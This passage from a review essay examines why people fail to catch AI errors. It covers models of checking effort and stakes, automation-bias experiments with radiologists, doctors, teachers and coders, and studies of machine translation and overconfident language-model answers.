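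*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result with a simpler rule. A rational person accepts the AI's answer if its chance of being right is at least their own chance of being right, minus the cost of effort divided by the amount at stake. With the numbers above and β = 0.5, that threshold is 75% − 2.5/14, or about 57%, so the person would accept the AI's answer, which has a 65% chance of being right.

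Experiments support this cost-benefit view. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), people solved mazes with a simulated AI. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's explanation was easier to check or when a correct answer earned more money. Holstein and colleagues asked 180 people to classify distorted images with AI advice. A bonus for solving the image independently, offered only where the AI's confidence was low, reduced overreliance and improved results. Offering a flat bonus on every image led some people to put earning it ahead of accuracy. Both experiments used short, artificial tasks, so they are good evidence that effort and rewards matter but weaker evidence of how much they matter at work or at home.

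### When checking costs some people more

In the model, a given amount of checking is equally hard for every worker, but real users find it harder to look up a source on a slow connection, in a second language, or with a screen reader.

Suppose checking takes one worker twice as much effort as it takes others. At β = 0.5, the level of α above which checking is worthwhile doubles to about 0.36. A worker with α = 0.3, who would otherwise have checked and succeeded 71% of the time, now doesn't check and succeeds 65% of the time, with no change in skill. In this example, doubling the effort has the same effect on detection as halving α. An observer who sees only how many errors each person catches can't tell whether someone lacks skill or finds checking more laborious. Training would help with a lack of skill, but if the problem is effort, checking needs to be made easier.

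The effort of checking depends partly on the product's design. In the *HANSEL* (2026) user study, people checking the answers of web-browsing agents sometimes ignored the answer and redid the whole task in their own browser. When they had interactive evidence beside the answer, they reached correct answers faster and with less effort.

Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, where expensive mobile data, unreliable connections and scarce local reference sources can make checking harder. Of the 385 whose answers they could classify, 43% reported problems with infrastructure and 34% reported outputs that were unreliable or locally irrelevant. Among people who had encountered such outputs, 91.5% said they verified answers, compared with 80.8% of those who had not.

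The link between encountering unreliable outputs and checking more fits the model, because a higher error rate makes checking more worthwhile. Causation could also run the other way, since people who check more will find more unreliable outputs. Infrastructure problems showed little or no relationship with verification, although the model predicts that people check less when checking takes more time or effort. The survey measured whether people said they checked and how many sources they used, but not how much time or effort checking took or how many errors they found, so it is only weak evidence against the prediction.

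### As AI errors become rarer

When the AI is right 65% of the time, workers have many errors to find. If it were right 95% of the time and everything else in the example stayed the same, checking at β = 0.5 would be worthwhile only for workers with α above 1.25. Because α goes no higher than 1 in the example, nobody would check. All workers would then succeed 95% of the time, and differences in their skill would no longer affect their results, although people for whom the AI made more errors would still get worse results. With higher stakes, some workers would check again.

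Employers can pay people to check AI output, but this gets more expensive as errors become rarer. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that if a worker's pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the minimum payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate. If errors become ten times rarer, that minimum becomes at least ten times larger. More elaborate payment rules based on accuracy slow this growth but can't stop it. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors and paying a bonus for catching them, so that the reward for effort no longer depends on how often the AI fails. Another option, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, is to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look. Consumers have no employer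 to pay them for checking, and their own reward for it also shrinks as errors become rarer.

A better AI can also lower a worker's success rate. At β = 0.8 and α = 0.1, a worker facing the AI with a 65% success rate does the task by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating becomes the better choice, and the worker's success rate falls to 70%. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, find that better AI always helps if people judge it accurately. The two results are compatible because Qi and Wang measure total output, with the worker spending the saved time on more projects, while Huang and colleagues look at a single task.

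### Knowing the odds

Huang and colleagues' basic model assumes that workers know how accurate the AI is. In an extension, workers believe it is right 70% of the time when it is actually right 65% of the time. The worker with β = 0.8 and α = 0.1 then delegates without checking, and success drops from 75% to 65%. Similarly, in Qi and Wang's model, people who overrate the AI reduce their own effort so much that a more capable system can lower total output.

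Workers also need to know how well they check. At β = 0.5, someone whose α is 0.1 but who believes it is 1 would put in an effort of 0.68 and expect to succeed 80% of the time, but would actually succeed 68% of the time. People do misjudge their own ability this way, and telling them to check harder would not correct the belief.

Skill at checking is also separate from skill at the task in the model. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, argues that the two often go together. When there is no easy test, judging whether a proof step is valid takes essentially the same competence as writing it. The model's most alarming case, a capable worker who checks badly, is therefore less common than the example suggests. Suppose the worker with α = 0.1 would succeed only 50% of the time unaided. The AI then raises that worker's success rate to 65%, and the gap to the best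 checker in the table shrinks from 25 points to 15. Weak checkers would still miss every error the AI made, but they would be better off than without it.

### Who bears the cost of an undetected error

People have a reason to check only if they expect to suffer from the errors they miss. If the worker lost nothing from failure (l_W = 0), checking at β = 0.5 would be worthwhile only above α ≈ 0.41, instead of above 0.18. If the gain from success and the loss from failure both doubled, even the worker with α = 0.1 would switch to doing the task by hand. Silent errors weaken the incentive to check. In the tax example, the return would seem successful until the penalty arrived. Someone who never hears of a mistake learns nothing from it about the value of checking.

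Penalizing people for wrong answers does not fully restore their caution. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, choosing questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In one of the five experiments, with 843 participants, some people gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question. They could decline to answer any question without losing money.

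| | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no AI available | 28% | 27% |
| Correct, AI available | 11% | 16% |
| Declined to answer, no AI available | 32% | 41% |
| Declined to answer, AI available | 2% | 8% |

Money made people with access to the AI more accurate and more willing to decline, as the cost-benefit view predicts. They also asked for advice less often. But they still did much worse than people without the AI, although the stake was small, at ten cents. The gap could come from a bias towards any fluent answer or from a reasonable expectation that an AI would know about films, and the experiment does not separate the two.

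### Users with no manual alternative

In the model, weak checkers can avoid the AI's errors by doing the task by hand, as the worker with β = 0.8 and α = 0.1 does. Huang and colleagues test what happens if a time limit removes this option. Manual work takes 1 unit of time, so when this worker has only 0.6, they delegate without checking and succeed 65% of the time instead of 75%.

Some users could not do the task themselves even with unlimited time, such as a person who needs a letter in a language they cannot write. For them, p_w is zero, which makes the bracket in the verification surplus negative. Checking is then never worthwhile, and the success rate stays at 65% however carefully they check. This result is too pessimistic because, in the model, noticing an error helps only if the user can redo the task. A user who can't fix a bad letter can still decide not to send it, or ask someone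 else for help.

Suppose that discarding a wrong result leaves the user with a payoff of 0 instead of a loss of 6. Noticing errors is then worth 0.35 × 6 = 2.1 per unit of φ, and checking is worthwhile when α is above about 0.24. An easy way to reject a result therefore gives people a reason to check even when they could never produce the right answer. This gives little incentive to users who have no other source of evidence, because their α is close to zero whatever they do.

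### What the X-ray data can show

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with a dataset in which 33 clinicians read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. They use one clinician and 38 cases, and count a case as right only if the reading matches expert labels on all 14 conditions. The clinician got 17 cases right alone and 15 with the AI, and the AI alone got 14.

From these figures they infer that the clinician noticed about 9% of the AI's errors. That estimate rests on a single case, the difference between 15 and 14. The model also does not account for false alarms, and they left out cases where the AI was right and the clinician alone was wrong, in which they say the clinician appeared to override a correct output.

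Huang and colleagues present the calculation only to show how a hospital could translate its records into values for α and β. The calculation assumes that people choose their effort rationally and uses that assumption to work out how much the clinician cares about success, so it doesn't test whether the assumption is true. With the resulting values, the model predicts that this clinician would rather work without the AI. The data can't confirm this, because clinicians in the experiment didn't choose when to see the AI's predictions.

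## Expertise in the task

In the model of delegating and checking, each worker has a fixed level of skill at finding errors. Much of that skill comes from task expertise, which means knowledge of and practice at the job the AI is helping with. An expert can compare the AI's answer with their own, and can usually correct it if it is wrong.

Skill with AI is different from expertise in the task. It includes knowing how to phrase a request and where AI systems tend to fail. A retired accountant who has never used a chatbot has expertise in accounting but no skill with AI, and a teenager who uses one all day may have that skill but know little accounting. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in AI literacy, still reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained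 planted errors.

Researchers usually measure task expertise by years of experience or level of training. These measures are crude, since a doctor with fifteen years in general practice may not have looked closely at many eardrums.

### Doctors who receive wrong suggestions

The most direct experiments come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

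| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did better than the others but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

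Sánchez points out that the system was simulated, the readings had no consequences for patients, and the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The error rate affects how much experience matters overall. At the experiment's rate of 30%, the very experienced group would beat the inexperienced one by about 9.5 percentage points across all mammograms. If the radiologists responded the same way to an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, the gap would be less than four points. They might well respond differently, because people have less reason to look for errors when they are rarer.

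Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so their figures don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, once with a commercial AI product and once without, at least four weeks apart. They were looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. In ten of the scans, the software had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there.

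| Readers (three in each group) | Rated the software's false findings "certainly not present", without and with AI | Found the real aneurysms, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Residents in their first year of neuroradiology | 63% → 23% | 69% → 100% |
| Qualified radiologists | 60% → 47% | 97% → 97% |
| Qualified neuroradiologists | 63% → 63% | 94% → 97% |

Without AI, the residents were as good as the specialists at dismissing these spots, but unlike the specialists, they gave up this judgement when the software disagreed. With AI, they also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false findings, compared with 9 when they read the same scans without it.

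The residents had reason to defer to the software. They missed about three in ten real aneurysms without it and none with it. If they had simply distrusted it, they would have lost that gain. The experiment is good evidence that false findings can sway beginners, but it had only three readers at each level, too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, used a much larger group of 259 Swedish medical students and primary care doctors. The participants diagnosed 21 photographs of eardrums, then did so again with advice from an invented AI that was right about 18 of them. Their overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. On the three photographs with wrong advice, it fell in every group:

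| Clinical experience | Correct alone | Correct after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% |

Hedman and colleagues nevertheless write that the most experienced doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". They base this on an index of automation bias. Judging by their overall counts, the index appears to be the number of correct diagnoses that people abandoned after wrong advice, divided by the number they kept. The most experienced doctors scored 0.9, so they kept more correct diagnoses than they abandoned, but they still abandoned about 47%. Medical students scored 1.4, which means they abandoned about 58%.

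People who would have changed their answers on a second viewing anyway probably account for little of the drop, since participants changed a correct diagnosis only 9% of the time when the AI agreed with it. The three photographs were harder than the rest, which may have made people more willing to defer to the AI.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested a real but weak system that was right about only 12 of 21 sets of X-rays of arms and hands. In the study, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers each judged three sets before and after seeing the AI's output. When the AI was right, both groups improved by similar amounts, 13.0 points for students and 14.7 for qualified staff. When it was wrong, students lost 9.6 points and qualified staff 4.3. Students said they had changed their minds in 32.7% of cases, and qualified staff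 in 19.3%. However, the groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, and four in ten participants viewed the X-rays on a phone.

In these four experiments, wrong advice swayed every group except the three neuroradiologists. Kim and colleagues tested them only on findings that the software had invented, not on findings it had missed. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of missed findings, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Skitka had seen the same kind of omission error in students using a joystick. The eye-tracking study was small, and its cases included far more AI errors than readers would meet in a normal working day.

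### What learners already know

Students often ask a chatbot about things they don't yet understand, where they are least able to judge its answers. In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023) tested how much prior knowledge helps. They showed 102 first- and second-year physics students three questions, each with four answers presented as ChatGPT's. ChatGPT had written three of the answers to each question, all of them wrong, incomplete or misleading, and the researchers had written the fourth, which was correct.

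Most of the students had seen the first question, on rolling motion, with its solution a few weeks earlier. The second asked them to apply recent material on waves. On both questions, they rated the correct answer as the most scientifically accurate. The third question, which was new to most of them, asked why scraps of paper gather in the middle of a glass of stirred water. On that question, they rated one of ChatGPT's flawed answers as highly as the correct one.

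Before seeing the answers, the students estimated how many marks they would get for each question in an exam. The more marks they expected, the further apart they rated the correct and the flawed answers. They rated the quality of the writing about the same for all the answers, so it gave them little help in telling the correct answers from the flawed ones.

The study used a January 2023 version of ChatGPT, and current models make far fewer mistakes in introductory physics. The students could also compare four answers, whereas someone using a chatbot usually sees one. Still, the results suggest that task expertise can be very narrow, because the same students judged answers well on one mechanics question and poorly on another.

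### Marketing professionals and data analysis

People run into the narrowness of their expertise at work when they use AI to do a job close to their own. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, recruited ten people with degrees who worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data, but had no professional experience of programming or data science. The participants reviewed eight AI analyses of a fictional television company's sales. They read plain-language accounts of what the AI's code had done and never saw the code.

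Virk and Liu tried to make participants suspicious of the AI. Every task carried a highlighted note that the AI often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. The three best performers would get a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee, and everyone had to restate the AI's method in their own words before looking for flaws.

Participants did not find any of the flaws consistently. Only one person spotted many of them, and everyone missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. In one task, the AI tried to maximise sales but considered only levels of advertising and other factors that the company had already tried. Nobody objected, though spending more than before is an obvious option and questioning the limit takes no technical knowledge. In another, the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. Most participants missed this, although the effect of holidays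 on sales is basic marketing knowledge.

A lack of technical knowledge therefore can't be the whole explanation. Participants also found a fair number of technical flaws. Virk and Liu conclude that people struggled to apply what they knew in an unfamiliar technical setting, and that some had little interest in working through the method. Participants were better at spotting explicit mistakes than omissions. Some of their objections were wrong. For example, one person wanted more data for testing the AI's statistical model than for training it.

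The experiment shows that a warning and a modest reward are not enough, but it had no data scientists to compare with these participants, so it doesn't show how much technical training would have helped. A warning can have some effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 93% of the people who were warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of the others. But noticing that an AI is sometimes wrong is much easier than working out what is wrong with a particular analysis.

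Virk and Liu then recruited 18 new participants to test two changes to how the AI's account was presented. The first change broke the account into separate steps with headings. The second added two alternatives under each step, such as other ways to measure a model's accuracy. Each participant saw four analyses with only the steps and four with both the steps and the alternatives.

Showing the steps separately helped people notice one simple flaw. The task was to work out what would happen to sales at prices between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tested only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed this when they saw the steps alone, compared with five of ten in the first survey. Only four of nine noticed when they also saw the alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest that technical alternatives may have overwhelmed people when the real flaw was simple.

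On four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found by far the most flaws. Those flaws had little to do with the alternatives, which may have helped only by making people think harder about the analysis. These comparisons are only suggestive, because each version had nine people and the second survey used new AI analyses. Neither professional experience nor time spent on the task explained why some participants could tell when an alternative was better than the AI's choice and others could not.

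### People who build software by prompting

Running AI-written code seems like an easy way to test it. In vibe coding, people describe the software they want, run what the AI produces and ask for changes until it seems to work. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders: 54 with no programming background, 54 novices and 54 professional developers.

The three groups described the risks in much the same way. They did not differ significantly in how far they agreed that AI-generated code is fragile, hides deeper problems or is unfit for real use. They did differ in what they said they did about it:

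- About 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it. Non-developers were the only group in which anyone said they never did.
- Non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI for another attempt after an error, instead of finding the fault themselves.
- Non-developers were also more likely to give up on fixing code because they couldn't understand it. On a five-point scale of agreement, the median answer was 4 for non-developers, 3 for novices and 2 for professionals.

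Fawzy and colleagues call this a possible gap between perception and action. Based on their evidence, the gap is widest after something has visibly gone wrong. The groups gave similar answers about running code without checking it, testing it carefully and trusting code they didn't understand. A non-developer whose program crashes knows there is an error but may only be able to fix it by asking the AI system that wrote the code.

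Practice seemed to matter more than job title. When Fawzy and colleagues controlled for how much people coded with and without AI, which of the three groups they belonged to no longer predicted how they checked. People who coded more without AI reported checking more often. The effect was modest, and practice and job title were closely linked, since 46% of non-developers never coded without AI.

These answers are self-reported, so people may exaggerate how carefully they check, and professionals may feel more pressure to do so. The survey also can't show whether the checks found anything. Stakes could explain part of the difference, because someone whose job depends on the code has more reason to test it, and 68.5% of professionals used vibe coding for work, compared with 27.8% of non-developers. The shared awareness of risk may be shallow, since someone who has read about AI can agree that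 its code is often flawed without being able to name a flaw.

### Teachers who could work out the right mark

In the studies so far, people who accepted an error may not have known the right answer. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) largely avoided this problem in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work in the teacher's own subject, with five answers already labelled correct or incorrect. The work also carried a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which came at random from either a colleague or an AI grading system. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which should have received 8, and others saw work with only one, which should have received 2. The teachers then gave their own mark.

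When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were off from the correct mark by an average of 1.38 points if they believed the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.58 points if they believed it came from an AI. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds and workplaces, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the average error with a colleague. When the suggested mark was too generous, the average error was 1.93 points with a colleague and 1.81 with an AI, which is not a significant difference.

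The extra deference to AI is therefore fairly small and applies only to harsh marks. The gaps under both labels are much larger. The suggested mark was three points out, and after looking at the labelled answers, teachers were still 1.4 to 1.9 points out on average. Some may have disagreed about how much each answer was worth, but the effect of the AI label held up when Goulas and colleagues moved the correct mark by a point in either direction. Knowing how to mark work did not guarantee that a teacher would correct a wrong mark.

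Years of teaching made no significant difference to the effect of the AI label. The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or rated themselves highly on technology, and small or absent among their counterparts. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an article publicising the study, says that younger, more qualified and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. That claim is stronger than the data support. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because the uncertainty ranges for some of the groups overlap. Each estimate is also a difference between the AI and colleague conditions, so a group could have a large one because it was unusually good at correcting colleagues.

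The reason for the effect is also uncertain. Megalokonomou attributes it to people taking strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. The teachers' ratings of the grader's ability offer some support, but the teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, and they rated the AI's ability below the colleague's whether the marks were harsh or generous. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. People seem to find it hard to move away from any suggestion they have seen, and an AI label sometimes makes this worse.

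The teachers had little at stake because their decisions did not affect any real student's grade. In real jobs, the stakes can also discourage people from correcting errors they have noticed. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged to follow up on an AI finding even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk if they dismissed it and were wrong.

### Experts who reject good advice

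Experts also lose accuracy when they stick with a wrong answer after the AI gives the right one. In the eardrum experiment, participants kept a wrong diagnosis 746 times when the AI's was right, and gave up a right one 174 times when the AI's was wrong. Even the doctors with at least 11 years of experience, who reached 80% accuracy with the AI's help, would have reached 86% by accepting all its suggestions.

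Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments. The same shadow on an X-ray can mislead both a radiologist and an AI, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

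Sánchez reports a similar result for written cases. Fifty doctors scored a median of 76% on a test of diagnostic reasoning when they could consult GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and 74% when they could not. The model alone scored 92%. By contrast, in a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 105,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000.

Sánchez suggests that the difference lies in how easily a doctor can check the output. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the marketing professionals' trouble with written accounts of statistical methods. It also means that telling experts to be more sceptical could lead them to reject more good advice along with the bad.

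### Limits of experience on the job

Even experts who check every case carefully cannot see some faults. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial system meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Sánchez, an independent evaluation of more than 38,000 hospital stays found that the system missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were wrong. Doctors had not recognised how badly it performed, because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. Finding such a fault requires someone whose job is to analyse records from many patients.

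Expertise may also fade when people rely on AI. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, which examine the bowel with a camera. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. The study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the drop. If AI did cause it, the doctors became worse within months at noticing what the AI misses.

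## Language and translation

People who use a translation tool often can't compare its answer with their own, as an expert could, because they need the tool when they can't read one of the two texts. Google Translate alone handles about a trillion words a month for more than a billion users, according to Colliander's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (2026), a Swedish news article.

### Errors of wording and errors of meaning

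Researchers who evaluate translations distinguish fluency, which is how well formed the output is in the target language, from adequacy, which is how much of the original meaning it carries. A single sentence can contain both fluency errors (bad wording) and adequacy errors (wrong meaning).

*More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) quotes the translator Victoria Livingstone, who once received a machine translation of "HIP's asthma program" into Spanish. HIP was a health insurance plan, but Google Translate had written "asma de la cadera" (asthma of the hip). The Spanish is grammatical, so this is an adequacy error. Readers might still have suspected a mistake, since hips don't get asthma. If the tool had instead replaced asthma with another common illness, someone with only the Spanish text would have had no sign of the error.

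Anyone who reads the output language well can in principle spot a fluency error, but spotting an adequacy error takes knowledge of the original language or the subject, unless the result happens to be absurd. According to Colliander, experts warn that the errors that matter get harder to find as AI translations sound more natural.

Users' ability to notice mistakes also depends on whether they can read the source or the translation. A tenant who translates a letter from a foreign landlord can read the translation and at least notice bad wording. When the tenant translates a reply, they can't read the result, so they won't notice even gibberish. The landlord may notice it but can't know what the tenant meant.

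### The museum experiment

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people who do and don't know the source language cope with faulty translations. The researchers ran the experiment at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., and analysed the answers of 452 visitors. Each visitor helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost.

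In each of four rounds, visitors saw a short message in Spanish with an English translation. They rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures showed the place in the message, and said how confident they were in that choice. They then learned whether they had picked the right picture. The first and last translations were correct. The two in between were wrong, and each visitor saw one of three types of error, chosen at random:

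- Fluency errors that did not affect the choice of picture. One translation read "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol", where the last word should have been "tree".
- Adequacy errors that pointed to the wrong picture. "Había varias pantallas chicas" means that there were several small screens, but the translation read "There were several girls in glasses". The right picture showed a set of screens, and the wrong one showed an audience watching a girl in glasses.
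- Adequacy errors that did not affect the choice. The researchers reused the sentence about girls in glasses, for instance, but this time the right picture showed screens with women in glasses on them.

The results depended heavily on how well participants said they knew Spanish. In this table, a group "noticed" a type of error if it rated translations with that error significantly worse than correct ones.

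| Spanish | Visitors | Noticed fluency errors | Noticed adequacy errors | Misleading errors lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |

Each visitor saw only one type of error, so about 21 people without Spanish and 12 with high proficiency saw any given type. The differences among the highly proficient visitors must have been large to show up with so few people. The lack of a significant difference among visitors without Spanish is weaker evidence, since 21 people could easily have noticed some errors without producing a clear result.

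The most solid result is discouraging. People with some Spanish could tell when the wording was bad but not when the meaning was wrong, and the wrong meanings led them to the wrong pictures. "Some" Spanish is a broad, self-reported category that could include both people who remember a few words from school and people who can hold a conversation. A finer measure might show how much Spanish people need to notice wrong meanings.

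### Why people without Spanish missed errors in the English

Readers don't need Spanish to recognise that "Aol" is not an English word. When Xiao and colleagues prepared the materials, native English speakers judging the fluency of the English could detect errors like this. Yet visitors who didn't know Spanish did not rate the badly worded translations significantly worse than the correct ones.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that these visitors had no strategy for judging translations and relied on them because they did not know what else to do. People who knew less Spanish were less confident in their choices and gave the translations lower ratings, which fits this explanation better than blind faith in the tool. Someone who finds every translation equally doubtful has low sensitivity in the signal-detection sense, but is not credulous.

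The native speakers in the preparatory check judged whether the English was fluent, while the visitors judged whether it was a good translation. A visitor without Spanish might reasonably have thought that odd English reflected an odd message, or that "aol" was the name of an exhibit. A little Spanish removes that uncertainty, because the original message ended in "árbol" (tree), a word many beginners know. Similarly, the "children's bros" in another translation were "libros" (books).

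Some of the fluency errors also changed the meaning, such as one that turned a sticky note into a "sticky book". The advantage of people with some Spanish may therefore come partly from recognising individual words in the original rather than from reading the English more critically.

Visitors who chose the wrong picture were not necessarily showing automation bias. Everyone had to pick one of two pictures, and those who didn't know Spanish had little to go on except the translation, so following it was sensible even if they doubted it. Outside a museum, a person in doubt could ask a Spanish speaker or decide not to act on the message.

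Visitors who had seen misleading errors were more likely to say they had compared the Spanish with the English, but those who knew little Spanish still chose the wrong picture more often.

After the four rounds, visitors again rated their willingness to use the translator on a five-point scale. The average was 2.81 among those who had seen fluency errors, 2.90 among those whom adequacy errors had misled, and 3.00 among those who had seen adequacy errors but had not been misled. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that experiencing the effects of errors can teach people to be careful. The differences are statistically significant but very small. Fluency errors, though harmless, also put visitors off at least as much as adequacy errors that had led them to a wrong answer. In ordinary use, nobody tells people when a fluent translation has misled them.

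The experiment had low stakes. Its participants were visitors to a language museum who volunteered for the study there, so they may have read more carefully than most people. Half of the translations were wrong, far more than a current tool would get wrong with such simple sentences. Xiao and colleagues created some of the errors by distorting the Spanish before translating it.

Current tools rarely write anything like "aol". Fewer errors help everyone, but if the museum results hold more widely, a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones that only a proficient reader of the original can find. Livingstone's example is consistent with this, since ChatGPT now translates the phrase about the asthma program correctly.

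AI translators still make mistakes. Canada introduced one across its federal public service in June 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026). MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reports that the tool made many errors in its first six months. The public service employs people who can read both the English and French texts, but most people who translate a letter at home have no one like that to check the translation.

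### What speakers of a language can see

A Cree speaker's review of one text shows how much noticing AI mistakes can depend on knowing the language. *AI* (2024), from ALTLab, a language laboratory at the University of Alberta, contains corrections to an apparently AI-generated list of words in Cree, an Indigenous language of Canada. Of the seven words, two had the right meaning, two were roughly right and three were wrong. The list gave "amisk" as "time", although it means "beaver", and "êkwa" as "thing", although it means "and".

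Someone who didn't know Cree could have become suspicious of this text, because one of its English example sentences repeated "if you embrace it" three times. But only someone who knew Cree could identify the wrong words and supply "kîkway" as the right word for "thing". Learners, who are the likely readers of a word list, cannot do either.

People who can't read a language also publish machine translations in it. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* estimated that machine-translated text appeared in more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences in the Wikipedia edition in Inuktitut, another Indigenous language of Canada. In the Greenlandic edition, people who did not speak the language had published nearly every article, and one article gave Canada's population as 41. Its publisher could have caught that mistake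 without knowing Greenlandic, because the figure was a numeral. Catching most of the other mistakes would have required a Greenlandic speaker, and hardly any Greenlandic speakers had ever contributed to the edition.

These errors can spread to other AI systems. Wikipedia is sometimes the largest source of online text in a small language. If nobody detects the mistakes on its pages, AI systems later trained on them may make more mistakes in that language. A group's low detection rate can therefore raise its error rate, although the formula for uncorrected errors treats the two as separate.

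A fluent, accurate translation can also be wrong for its readers. Livingstone and a colleague from Mexico City once translated an American public notice that compared water pollution to rubber duckies. The colleague found a literal translation bizarre because rubber duckies don't have the iconic status there that they have in the United States. As Livingstone remembers it, they wrote "toys" instead. When Livingstone gave the phrase to ChatGPT in 2025, it translated it literally.

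Professional writers in *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) found similar faults in grammatically acceptable AI text. They corrected badly chosen words in French, a mistake about Ramadan in Arabic, and passages that read like literal translations from English. Someone who learned one of these languages from a textbook might miss all of these faults. Because the participants write for a living, their results don't show how much an ordinary native speaker would notice.

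### How certain an answer sounds

People who can't judge the content of an answer may rely on how certain it sounds. "It might be Tarawa" gives them more reason to check than "It is definitely Tarawa". This cue is useful only if the AI sounds more certain when it is right and readers recognize certainty and doubt in its wording. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) examined both conditions in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*.

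The researchers first gave GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1 the same 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They used ten worked examples to show the models how to add a phrase such as "I'm sure it's A" or "It might be B". Human raters then sorted GPT-4o's phrases into weak, moderate and strong expressions of certainty.

Rathi and colleagues measured overconfidence as the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong. This is different from the share of all answers that were both strongly worded and wrong. These are the results for GPT-4o, together with those of a later experiment on human readers:

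| Language | GPT-4o answers that included a certainty phrase | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Strongly worded answers that people relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29% | 11% | 66% |
| French | 89% | 16% | 55% |
| German | 55% | 15% | 62% |
| Japanese | 77% | 15% | 79% |
| Mandarin | 23% | 18% | Not tested |

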